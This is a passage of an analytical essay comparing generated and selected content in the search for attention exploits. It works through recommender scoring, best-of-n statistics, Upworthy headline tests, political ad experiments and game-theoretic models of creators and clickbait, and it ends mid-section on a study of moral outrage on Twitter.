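# Generated versus selected content in the search for attention exploits

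## What changes when content is generated instead of selected?

Recommenders choose most of what people see on social media, video apps and shopping sites. A recommender scores existing items for a viewer and shows the highest-scoring ones. The items come from a pool, the finite set of videos, posts, articles or products already made. A generator is a model that produces new text, images, audio or video. Generators are now good and cheap enough to supply the items, and some companies have begun to train them on the same records of clicks and viewing that recommenders learn from. Critics of the technology worry most about content that captures attention against the viewer's interest. Recommenders already find and spread such content, and it is an open question how much more effective the search for it becomes when the system can also generate content.

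### How a recommender works

A recommender first retrieves a shortlist of candidates with a fast, rough search, because the pool may hold millions of items. It then scores each candidate for the viewer, ranks them, shows the top few, and logs what the viewer does.

Scoring is the most important step. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which the model turns the user *u* and the item *i* each into a list of numbers, then combines the two lists into one score, *f*(*u*, *i*), which estimates how well the item suits the user. One common way to combine the lists is to multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The log of users' clicks is then used to train later scoring. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026), by Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest, counts this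 use of the log to improve later results among the traditional jobs of machine learning on such platforms. Users benefit because a platform can apply what it knows of their tastes to large collections they have never looked through, as *Push and Pull* (2024) points out.

Engineers use the term engagement for logged behaviour such as clicks, likes, watch time and purchases. The simplest measure is the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown. To compare two versions of something, a company runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to the versions and compares the outcomes. Suppose 10,000 people see headline A and 300 click, while another 10,000 see headline B and 360 click. The click-through rates are 3 and 3.6 percent, so B draws a fifth more clicks than A. That difference is B's potency relative to A, where potency means how much a piece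 of content changes a measured response compared with a named alternative.

Platforms tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these indicate how much attention they can sell to advertisers, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

A generator can learn from the same numbers through a predictor, a model that estimates how people will respond to content. The predictor becomes a reward model when developers use its scores to train a generator or to choose among its outputs. For example, the generator writes several headlines, the reward model scores them, and training makes headlines like the high-scoring ones more likely.

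### What counts as an attention exploit

A reader clicks on the headline "Doctors beg patients to stop eating this fruit", learns that people with a rare kidney condition should avoid starfruit, and leaves annoyed. Another reader clicks on "How to fix a dripping tap in ten minutes", follows the instructions and fixes the tap. The log shows a click in both cases.

Only the fruit headline is an attention exploit, meaning content that captures attention or action through a weakness in how people respond, with a result they would not endorse on reflection. The weakness here is that people find it hard to leave a vague threat to their health unresolved. The tap headline is merely attractive. Click-through rate cannot distinguish the two, so a system that maximises clicks has no basis for ranking one above the other. Telling them apart requires another measurement, such as asking readers afterwards.

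When Facebook asked users about content they had engaged with, their answers didn't always match their clicks. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2018 post, which Katz quotes in an essay on sensational content, that people engage more with posts the closer those posts come to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". This is an executive's summary of internal research, but it is somewhat more credible because it reflects badly on his own platform.

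Attention exploits differ from two related problems, bad inferences from good data and dark patterns. John Battelle gives an example of the first in *Advertising Built Generative AI. It's About to Rebuild It* (2026). His wife clicked on some links about the Jeffrey Epstein scandal and then found her feed full of it, which she had not wanted. The recommender treated a few clicks as evidence of a lasting interest, which can happen even if no post in the feed is an exploit. *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* (2025) uses the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition of a dark pattern as an interface whose designers knowingly confuse users, obstruct their real preferences or manipulate them into acting. A dark pattern is part of the interface and requires a designer who knows about it, whereas an attention exploit is in the content, and a ranking system can spread one to millions of people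 without anyone at the company having read it.

### The argument that generation is stronger

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2025, shortly after Google released its video generator Veo 3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* reproduces much of his post. Karpathy wrote that on TikTok, human creators learn what people like and ranking algorithms learn whom to show it to, which together make a "very, very poor optimizer", though one good enough to get people addicted. When a neural network generates the videos, its developers can adjust it by gradient descent, which changes the network's internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that raises a chosen score. That score could be watch time, ad clicks or even the widening of the viewer's pupils. Karpathy added that improving only the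 prompts, without changing the network, might already be a strong enough method.

Let *v*(*x*) be how strongly a given viewer responds to item *x*, *P* the pool a recommender selects from, and *G* everything a generator could make. However good its scoring, a recommender can do no better than the largest *v* in *P*. A system that can also generate items can reach the largest *v* in *P* and *G* together, which is never smaller and may be larger. Engineers who want better recommendations, not exploits, object to the same limit. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, Not Recommend*, object that recommendation can only filter what exists, and *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) questions the assumption that an engaging item exists for every user at every moment.

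The logic is sound but doesn't prove much. It doesn't show how large the gap between the two maxima is, and the gap could be tiny if the pool already holds something close to the best. It also doesn't show that a generator would find the better item, since most of *G* is worthless and someone has to search it. Karpathy's point about gradients also has a flaw. Developers can compute gradients through the network but not through the viewer, because a person's reactions can't be differentiated. They must either substitute a predictor for the viewer, and accept its errors, or learn by trial and error from real reactions.

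Karpathy offered an expectation but no measurements to support it. The Algorithmic Bridge goes further and predicts content 10 or 100 times more addictive than today's and young people watching 12 hours a day, also without supporting data.

*Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated* (Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, emphasizes speed. It argues that the loop between making content and learning from it will shrink to seconds, so that a model can fit its output to each viewer in real time. Brunelle's conference notes, *NeurIPS 2025*, record the speaker's description of a platform that shows a video, observes the reaction and adjusts. Khraishi and colleagues expect compulsive use on an unprecedented scale if the platform's income depends on engagement. They draw on clinical observations of social media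 addiction and on neuroscience. That evidence concerns how people respond to current feeds, so the claim about generated feeds is a forecast.

### Four changes under one name

"Generation" bundles together four changes, and any of them can happen without the others.

The most obvious change is that there are more candidates to choose from. An editor may write three headlines for an article where a model writes three hundred. Even if the model is no better than the editor on average, the best of three hundred will probably beat the best of three, if someone can identify it. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia observed this process in a study of AI video makers in China between 2023 and 2025. These creators produce clips in bulk and test different formats. Some of the resulting formats, including a bizarre one that combines pets, dancing and motorcycles, have drawn tens of millions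 of views. People still chose what to try, and who saw the clips still depended on the platform's recommender.

A generator might also produce better candidates on average, so that a typical headline from the model beats a typical headline from the editor, regardless of how many each produces. An A/B test between one typical item of each kind can check this.

Generated content can also be tailored, meaning changed according to data about the individual viewer. Recommenders already personalise the choice of item, but everyone shown a given video sees the same version. Liu and colleagues trained a model to produce images for individual users from their histories, and found, on two datasets and in a user study, that the images fitted those users' past preferences. An image can fit someone's taste without holding their attention longer, and a proper test of tailoring would compare a viewer's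 own version with one made for somebody else.

The last change is repeated improvement from feedback, where reactions to one batch of content shape the next. Human creators do this too, but over days or weeks. The loop that Khraishi and colleagues describe would take seconds. Its strength would show only over many rounds, as a widening gap between content that has been through the loop and content that has not.

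People often take evidence for one of these changes as evidence for all of them. For example, an experiment in which AI-written advertisements beat human-written ones does not test tailoring if the advertisements did not vary by viewer.

### The sceptical reply

Sceptics answer that the pool is already enormous and that people keep adding to it. The marketing writer Seth Godin, in *The end of the content shortage* (2026), notes that Spotify holds millions of songs with only a few plays each, and argues that demand for content has hit "the wall of enough". On this view, another million items would change little. Creators have also spent years copying whatever worked, so the best-performing content already reflects a long search.

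The most careful sceptical work comes from research on misinformation. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) judged fears of greater quantity, quality and personalisation all overblown. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, where Simon worked, gives some of the reasons: higher quality can make content look less authentic, better generators do little to improve the data systems that targeting depends on, and most people ignore targeted messages. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that the bottleneck had always been distributing disinformation, not making it. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the predicted effects had not occurred. One reason it gives is that reaching anyone is difficult in an oversaturated information landscape. It cites an experiment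 in which about 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

These findings only partly apply to attention. Changing a vote is much harder than getting someone to watch another video, and people can watch for hours without changing their minds about anything. The distribution argument also depends on who generates the content, because a propagandist has to compete for a place in the feed, while a platform that generates its own content controls what the feed shows.

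In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim that there is already enough content. ("Slop" is the usual insult for mass-produced AI content.) They grant that the world as a whole has plenty, but any one person would eagerly watch some things that nobody has made because the audience is too small to cover the cost. A generator brings that cost close to zero. 404 Media's *The Hyperpersonalized AI Slop Silo Machine Is Here* describes makers of AI content moving into ever narrower niches, down to posts about a particular flood in Texas, for recommenders to show to whoever seems interested.

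That answers the sceptics' doubts about engagement better than their doubts about exploits. Someone who finally gets a video about an obscure hobby may be delighted with it, and Kommers and colleagues themselves defend slop as something people use. Measurement is needed to find out whether the gaps in the pool of existing content also contain stronger exploits than those already in circulation.

### Two meanings of "generative recommendation"

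Engineers use the phrase "generative recommendation" for systems that create content, but more often for systems that don't. Hou and colleagues define it broadly, as any use of generative models in the recommendation process. Their definition covers models that generate training data, models that make recommendations, and models that produce something for the user to read or watch, such as an explanation or a new item. Only a system that makes new items is not limited to the existing pool.

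The confusion comes mostly from models that recommend items by predicting a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes that describes an item's content. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build one. A model first turns a video into a list of numbers. The system finds the closest match in a fixed table of such lists, subtracts it, finds the closest match to the remainder in another table, and so on. The sequence of table positions is the ID. A recommender can then predict the ID of the next video a user will want, one code at a time, much as a language model predicts words.

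The model generates a code, which the system uses to look up an existing video, so the viewer still gets an item from the pool. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* uses the clearer name "generative retrieval" for this.

Most possible codes describe videos that are missing from the pool because nobody has made them. Each table in the system that Cheng and colleagues built at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou has 8,192 entries, and three such tables in a row would allow about 550 billion codes, far more than any platform has videos. A retrieval system can only return an existing video whose code is close to the predicted one, whereas Cheng and colleagues pass the predicted code to a video generator.

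## How far can selection from a fixed pool go?

How much a generator could add depends on how strong the best item in the existing pool is. In a large pool, that item will be far above average. But the best item's strength rises only slowly as the pool grows, and the recommender has to find that item using an imperfect score.

### The best of *n* items

Best-of-*n* selection means taking the highest-scoring of *n* candidates. Suppose the candidates' potency follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that roughly fits people's heights. About two-thirds of candidates then lie within one standard deviation, or spread, of the average, and about one in 740 lies more than three spreads above it.

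If the score is perfect, selection always picks the strongest of the *n* candidates. Its strength should be near the level that only one candidate in *n* exceeds. In a normal distribution, the share of candidates more than *t* standard deviations above the average falls roughly as e^(−*t*²/2). Setting this share equal to 1/*n* gives *t* = √(2 ln *n*), where ln is the natural logarithm. This estimate is too high because the true share is smaller than e^(−*t*²/2), but the error shrinks as *n* grows.

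| Number of items | Expected best, in spreads above the average | Rough estimate, √(2 ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 29 billion | 6.6 | 6.9 |

The last row is a pool the size of YouTube. The research firm Omdia estimated that the site had 29 billion videos at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). YouTube's own figure for April 2025 was more than 20 billion uploads, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Celebrates 20 Billion Videos Uploaded for 20th Anniversary*. Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, independently estimated 13.3 billion by trying random video addresses and counting how many led to a video. The differences hardly matter here, since even 13.3 billion videos give an expected best of 6.5 spreads.

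Picking the best of about 12 billion items gains twice as much as picking the best of a thousand. A pool ten times the size of YouTube would add only a third of a standard deviation to the gain from YouTube itself. This supports the sceptics' point that another million items would change little, provided the new items resemble the old ones.

The calculation treats every video as a separate draw, which overstates the effective size of the pool, because many videos are near-copies of others or in a language the viewer doesn't speak. But even if only one YouTube video in a hundred is a candidate for a given viewer, the best of those 290 million is still 5.9 spreads above the average.

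### Choosing with an imperfect score

No platform knows an item's potency before showing it. It ranks items by a predictor's score, and what matters is the correlation between that score and true potency, which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. If both follow normal distributions, an item whose score is two standard deviations above average has an expected potency of two spreads above average multiplied by the correlation. Applying this to the top-scoring item gives

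expected gain ≈ correlation × spread × expected best of *n*

The expected potency of the chosen item is this gain plus the pool's average. Pool size affects only the last factor, which grows the slowest.

Here is an example with invented figures. The average video holds a viewer for 60 seconds, the spread is 20 seconds, the predictor's correlation is 0.3 and the pool holds 29 billion videos. The recommender's choice then holds the viewer for about 100 seconds. Changing one thing at a time has these effects:

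- Ten times as many videos add 2 seconds.
- An average of 66 seconds instead of 60 adds 6.
- A spread of 25 seconds instead of 20 adds 10.
- A correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.3 adds 13.

Suppose a generator offers only 1,000 candidates, with the same average, spread and predictor. Its best-scoring video holds the viewer for 79 seconds, about 20 seconds less than the pool's best-scoring video. The generator would match the pool if its average video held people 20 seconds longer, or if the predictor's correlation doubled. So where the pool is already huge, the ability to produce many candidates is a weak reason to expect generation to do better than selection. The number of candidates matters more where the pool is tiny, as with the handful of headlines an editor writes for one article.

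The formula also applies to exploits. Suppose a headline's click rate has two independent parts, one from how useful the story looks and one from tricks such as a vague threat. If the tricks account for a quarter of the variance in click rates (the spread squared), on average a quarter of the gain from selection comes from stronger tricks. Selecting headlines for clicks therefore increases exploitation even if the platform doesn't intend it.

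### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-*n* selection is also a standard way to improve the output of language models. Researchers in that field use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far selection shifts what the model produces. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made an item, averaged over the selected items. A divergence of zero means that selection has not changed how likely any item is.

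The value for best-of-*n* follows from ranks. Give each possible output a rank *u* between 0 and 1, the share of outputs that score below it. Before selection all ranks are equally likely. The best of *n* has rank *u* with density *n u*^(*n*−1), so the very top ranks become *n* times as common and the low ones almost vanish. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected items gives

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

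This is 1.4 for *n* = 10, 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 23.1 for *n* = 29 billion. The last figure equals 33 bits, slightly fewer than the 35 needed to record which of the 29 billion videos the recommender chose.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the frequency of the good output, however many samples one takes, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model rarely produces the same output twice, as with long texts or videos.

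Choosing the best of *n* samples can make any given output at most *n* times as likely. If a model writes a certain headline once in a trillion attempts, choosing the best of a thousand will produce it at most once in a billion. Training the model can raise those odds by any factor, which is one reason to expect more from a trained generator than from a larger batch of samples.

Within that limit, selection is efficient. Shifting a whole normal distribution up by *t* standard deviations produces a divergence of *t*²/2, and no other change with the same divergence raises the average more. At the divergence of best-of-1,000, such a shift would raise the average by 3.4 standard deviations, and selection raises it by 3.2. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives more general limits of this kind from how common extreme values are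 in the original distribution.

### The Upworthy headline tests

The best public data on selecting among human-made items come from Upworthy, an American news site founded in 2012 and famous for its clickable headlines. It ran a randomised test for every article. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015. They cover 150,817 packages, each a combination of headline and image, which the site showed 538 million times in total.

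Writers made several packages for a story, and editors tested those they thought most influential. The editors didn't calculate beforehand how many readers a test needed. They watched the clicks come in, stopped the test when they were satisfied, and usually published the winner. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) isolated 17,681 tests in which only the headline varied, with an average of 4.37 headlines each.

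Matias (2024) reported that 22 percent of the archive's tests, run from June 2013 to January 2014, may not have assigned readers at random, probably because a web cache served one version to everybody for a while and then switched to the next. Teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without those tests, and the findings held up.

In the training data for *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026), the median headline drew clicks from only 1.0 percent of the people it was shown to, and the 95th percentile was 3.1 percent. Much of that range reflects differences between stories. Packages also sometimes sat at the bottom of a page, where many of the people counted as viewers never saw them.

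Headlines for the same story can still differ greatly in click rate. In an example from Jung and An, an article about Batman's mental health had a click rate of 1.20 percent with the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." and 0.27 percent with "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" An editor who published the weaker headline would have lost more than three-quarters of the clicks. The pair is not typical, because Jung and An took only the most clearly separated pair from each test and chose this one to illustrate a mistake by language models.

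Choosing among four headlines is a more ordinary case. Suppose the average click rate is 1 percent and the true rates of headlines for one story have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With perfect measurement, the best of four would gain about 0.31 points over the average. But an Upworthy package had about 3,569 showings on average, according to Ye and colleagues, so a headline with a true rate of 1 percent would get 36 clicks, give or take 6. This chance variation of 0.17 points reduces the correlation between measured and true click rates to about 0.87. The expected gain falls to 0.87 × 0.31, or 0.27 points, so the published headline would draw about a quarter more clicks than an average one.

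Writing more headlines doesn't automatically help, because they share the same readers. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median Upworthy test had 14,342 showings in total. Dividing these among 16 headlines instead of 4 raises the expected gain to about 0.36 points. Dividing them among 300 leaves each headline with 48 showings and perhaps no clicks, and the gain falls to roughly 0.18 points, less than with 4. A publisher with 300 machine-written headlines therefore needs many more readers, or a predictor that can discard most of the headlines before anyone sees them. People can't do this by eye. Respondents in a survey by Ye and colleagues did no better than chance at picking the catchier headline from pairs with significantly different click rates.

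### The winner's curse

Noise also makes the winner look better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The headline with the highest measured click rate is usually a good headline that was also lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next readers.

In the example with four headlines and a spread of 0.3 points, the winner's measured click rate averages about 1.35 percent, while its true rate is 1.27 percent. With a spread of only 0.1 points, the measured rate is about 1.20 percent and the true rate is 1.05 percent, so three-quarters of the apparent gain is noise. Even with four equally good headlines, the apparent winner would have a measured rate of 1.17 percent. Upworthy's practice of watching the results and stopping tests at will could make the overstatement worse, because a test is more likely to end when a headline's measured rate is high by chance.

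*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the error. The first is the difference between the winner's measured result and its own true average, which matters to anyone forecasting future clicks. The second is the difference between the winner's measured result and the true average of the best version in the test. The two errors differ by the regret, which is the loss from deploying a version other than the best one.

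No single correction is best. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected average worked best for estimating the average result when versions differed greatly. Cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another to estimate its value, did better when versions were similar. Corrections often make an estimate less precise, so a company that corrects for bias may no longer be able to tell whether the new version beats the old one. The uncorrected averages did well for deciding which version to deploy.

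*Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (Coey and Hung, 2022) explains why it is easier to choose good items than to estimate their value accurately. Mistakes in selection mostly happen between items of nearly equal value, so they sacrifice little value. A publisher that tests everything can therefore move steadily towards more clickable headlines while overestimating how much each test gained. When comparing human and machine content, it is safer to measure a winner's potency in a new test with new viewers, especially if one side had many more candidates to choose from.

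### When a few items are far stronger

The slow growth in the table depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme items are very rare. They are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the share of items with a potency above *t* falls as 1/*t*³, a power law. Setting that share equal to 1/*n* gives *t* = *n*^(1/3), so every tenfold increase in the pool makes the best item about 2.2 times as strong, however large the pool already is. Adding many more candidates would then make the best item much stronger, whether they came from creators or from a generator.

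Heavy tails also affect how well an imperfect predictor works. If potency has heavy tails and the predictor's errors do not, the highest scores go mostly to exceptional items. If the errors have the heavier tails, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and adding candidates eventually stops helping.

Viewing figures look heavy-tailed. The least-watched 99 percent of YouTube videos account for 9 percent of viewing time, according to Omdia data reported in Cyprus Mail. But a recommender concentrates attention on the videos it picks, so a video's share of viewing is poor evidence of its potency.

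Randomised tests are better evidence. Coey and Hung compared two packages for each of 4,677 Upworthy articles and estimated how the true differences in click rate were distributed. The data had fatter tails than a normal distribution. A mixture of normal distributions with different widths fitted closely, which means that most changes of package made little difference and a few made a large one. The tail of such a mixture behaves like its widest component, so the best of *n* items still improves roughly as √(2 ln *n*), multiplied by that component's spread instead of the smaller overall spread. This is much slower growth than a power law would give. However, a sample of 4,677 is too small to show what a one-in-a-billion item would do, and a click rate can't exceed 100 percent, nor daily viewing 24 hours.

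### How much political advertisements differ

Political campaigns have tested enough human-made messages to estimate directly how much their effects vary. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 participants each watched one of 617 video advertisements, or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The archive includes every qualifying experiment, whatever its result.

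The average advertisement moved stated vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. After removing sampling noise, Hewitt and colleagues estimated the spread of true effects at 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. The 1.4 figure follows the correction in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The 0.5 figure is uncertain and compatible with no spread. On average, the spread was 51 percent of the mean effect.

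With that ratio and a normal distribution, a perfect test of 20 advertisements would find one nearly twice as persuasive as the average. The best of 1,000 would be about 2.7 times as persuasive, and the best of a million about 3.5 times. Even the estimate for 1,000 extrapolates far beyond what any campaign has tested.

Choosing without a test is much harder. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features that scholars and campaign consultants think important, such as tone, messenger and the use of facts. In the corrected figures, the main features together explained between 0 and 39 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Features that seemed to help in one election often did not in another. Hewitt and colleagues mention similar difficulties elsewhere, including in a study by Berman and Van den Bulte of 4,964 website experiments. The average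 change in those experiments had almost no effect, so a company that adopted changes without testing them would have gained almost nothing overall.

To estimate the value of testing, Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that gains one vote for every $200 of untested advertising. With a budget of $5 million, the campaign would gain about 25,000 votes without tests and 15,197 more with them. With $1 million, it would gain about 5,000 votes without tests and only 1,581 more with them, because a smaller campaign can afford fewer advertisements and fewer test viewers. At the estimated spread, it was best to spend 10 to 13 percent of the budget on testing.

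These gains depend on the untested assumption that the average effect and the differences between advertisements shrink in the same proportion outside a survey, where effects are far smaller (by a factor of about 100 in the calculation). If the differences shrink faster than the average, testing is less useful.

The simulation puts the cost of producing an advertisement at $15,000 and the cost of testing it at $2.50 per respondent. With about 700 viewers per advertisement, as in the presidential experiments, each test would cost about $1,800. If a generator made production free, a campaign could try about nine times as many advertisements for the same money, say 180 instead of 20. Even with perfect tests, and with generated advertisements that matched the human ones in average and spread, the winner's expected effect would rise only from about 1.95 to 2.4 times the average. A larger improvement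 would require advertisements that were better on average or more varied.

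## Do human creators already search for what holds attention?

A recommender cannot make content, but the people who supply its pool can see which items did well and make more like them. The pool therefore gets better at holding attention even if the recommender stays the same. Any measure of what a generator adds has to use this improving pool as its baseline.

### The creator's feedback loop

Suppose a creator posts a cooking video on YouTube. The recommender shows it to some viewers, and if they watch for long enough, shows it to more. The creator then sees on the statistics page that people stayed longest for the part where a pan caught fire. Without anyone at the platform asking for it, the creator opens the next video with a fire, and other cooking creators who notice its view count add fires to their own videos.

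Popular YouTubers earn more when they get more views, according to *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022). They can't see the numbers that the recommender uses to represent their videos, but they have detailed data on who watched and how those viewers arrived, so they proceed by trial and error and copy each other. Musicians have also changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules, according to *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022).

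When a platform changes its ranking, creators change what they make in response. After Facebook altered its main feed in 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned that it was boosting junk and divisive content. Negative political messaging also increased in Poland after the change. Hron and colleagues point out that A/B tests are poorly suited to detecting such effects. A platform can split viewers into two groups, but it can't easily split creators, who also take time to adapt.

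### How far the loop resembles evolution

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that makes many variations on a candidate, scores them, keeps the best and varies those again. Human creators take part in a similar process. They produce varied content, the recommender and its viewers select from it, and copying carries the selected features into new content.

Repeatedly building on the best video can produce a larger gain than choosing once from the same number of videos. Suppose ten creators each make a variation on the previous week's most potent video, and these variations differ by a quarter as much as videos in general do. The best of the ten will be nearly 0.4 standard deviations above the video it copied, measured on the scale of videos in general. After ten weeks, the gain is nearly 4 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 from making 100 unrelated videos at once and picking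 the best. This calculation assumes that people can tell which video was best and that new changes keep helping as often as they hurt. The second assumption eventually fails because repeating an idea, such as a pan fire, adds less each time.

Mutations in evolution are random, but human creators have ideas about what will work. They can also abandon a format altogether or combine successful ideas from unrelated channels. These abilities make their search faster than blind variation.

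Creators also reject things that might have worked. In a draft episode of *CoComelon*, a cartoon for children aged 1 to 3, a boy scorned a pacifier as something "for babies". Time reported in 2022 that the producers changed the script because many of their viewers use pacifiers. They did this before any audience data existed. An evolutionary algorithm would not reject content for such reasons unless someone built them into the score.

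### What creators converge on

Economists and computer scientists have modelled this competition as a game. They look for an equilibrium, a state in which no creator could do better by changing only their own content.

In Hron and colleagues' model, the recommender scores items in the usual way, from one list of numbers for the viewer and one for the item. The chance that a viewer sees an item is proportional to e^(score/*τ*). When the temperature *τ* is near zero, the top-scoring item gets nearly all the views, and raising *τ* gives lower-scoring items a larger share.

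When *τ* is high, creators are close to an equilibrium if they all make the same thing, aimed at the average viewer. They specialise when *τ* is low, because coming second in everybody's feed earns nothing. One might expect the reverse, since platforms spread views partly to give unusual content a chance. The model assumes that creators know exactly how a change in content will change its numbers, which Hron and colleagues call perhaps their least realistic assumption. It also fixes the overall size of every item's list, so creators can change whom they aim at but can't make an item appeal more to everyone.

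In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, items differ in strength as well as genre. An item's strength is the overall size *r* of its list of numbers, and making it costs *r*^*β*, where *β* sets how steeply the cost rises with strength. The recommender shows each viewer the item with the highest score. With two creators and two viewers who have entirely different tastes, both creators can settle on the same genre only if *β* is 2 or less. Above 2, pleasing both viewers is too expensive, so creators specialise and can make a profit. Whether they specialise doesn't depend on how many creators there are.

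The same model predicts that if cheaper tools cut every cost to a hundredth, creators will make stronger items until they are spending as much as before. With *β* = 2, items become ten times as strong, but the mix of genres and the creators' profits stay the same. Jagadeesan and colleagues call strength "quality", but in the model it is just whatever raises the recommender's score, which would include a trick that worked on everybody.

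### When ranking by engagement rewards clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, separate the two. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality *q* and its level of tricks *g*, such as a sensational title. In their main example:

- The item's engagement is *q* + *g*.
- It costs the creator *q* + *γg*, where *γ* is at least 0 and less than 1, so tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement.
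- The viewer's benefit is *q* − *g*/*t* + *α*, where *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks and *α* is the benefit from content that nobody put any effort into.

Viewers refuse anything with a negative benefit. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging item they would accept, and that item's creator earns 1.

A creator competing for viewers will add tricks before adding quality, up to the point where any more would make the viewer refuse to watch, which is *g* = *t*(*q* + *α*). Viewers tolerate more tricks when quality is higher, so the two increase together, and the best content on the platform is also the most manipulative. Immorlica and colleagues proved that this holds at every equilibrium if all viewers have the same tolerance and adding tricks takes effort or money.

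Working the example through for two creators, with *t* and *α* both equal to 1, gives these averages for the item the viewer sees:

| Platform ranks by | Cost of tricks, *γ* | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality | 0 or 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

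Immorlica and colleagues proved that if *α* is positive and all viewers have the same tolerance, viewers do worse under engagement ranking than under random choice, where creators put no effort into tricks or quality. With two kinds of viewer, either method can be better for viewers.

When tricks require more resources, quality falls, because creators still need the tricks and have less left for anything else. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, which would make tricks easier. In this example, quality rises from 0.14 to 0.67 when tricks require no resources, but the viewer is no better off because creators also use more tricks, which cancels the entire gain.

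A generative tool that made both quality and tricks ten times cheaper to produce would have a similar effect. With *γ* = 0, average quality would rise to 6.7 and tricks to 7.7, but the viewer's benefit would still be zero. If the platform ranked by quality instead, the same tool would raise the benefit from 1.67 to 7.7. In this model, whether viewers gain from cheaper production depends on the ranking rule.

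A platform that cares only about engagement might also prefer to rank by quality. Immorlica and colleagues constructed a case with many groups of viewers, each with a different tolerance, in which quality ranking produces more engagement than engagement ranking. Under engagement ranking, each creator aims at one group, can expect only a small audience, and so invests little. But platforms can't observe quality directly, although they could ask viewers about it.

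The model optimistically assumes that viewers know what an item is worth to them before they watch it, but the reader who clicked on the starfruit headline didn't know this beforehand. Real exploits can leave people worse off than if they had watched nothing, which the model rules out.

Immorlica and colleagues checked the link between quality and tricks using a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the author seemed and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was weak, at 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. Likes are a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger increases likes, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones.

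Platforms may also have a reason to show people content they don't want. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that rewards creators partly with attention. The platform's best policy is to show viewers some content that has negative value to them, even if it knows exactly what they like, because the exposure motivates creators to produce more.

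### Do people adjust to likes?

These models assume that creators respond to feedback. The best evidence that ordinary users do comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage in text and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about an airline passenger whom officers dragged off a plane.

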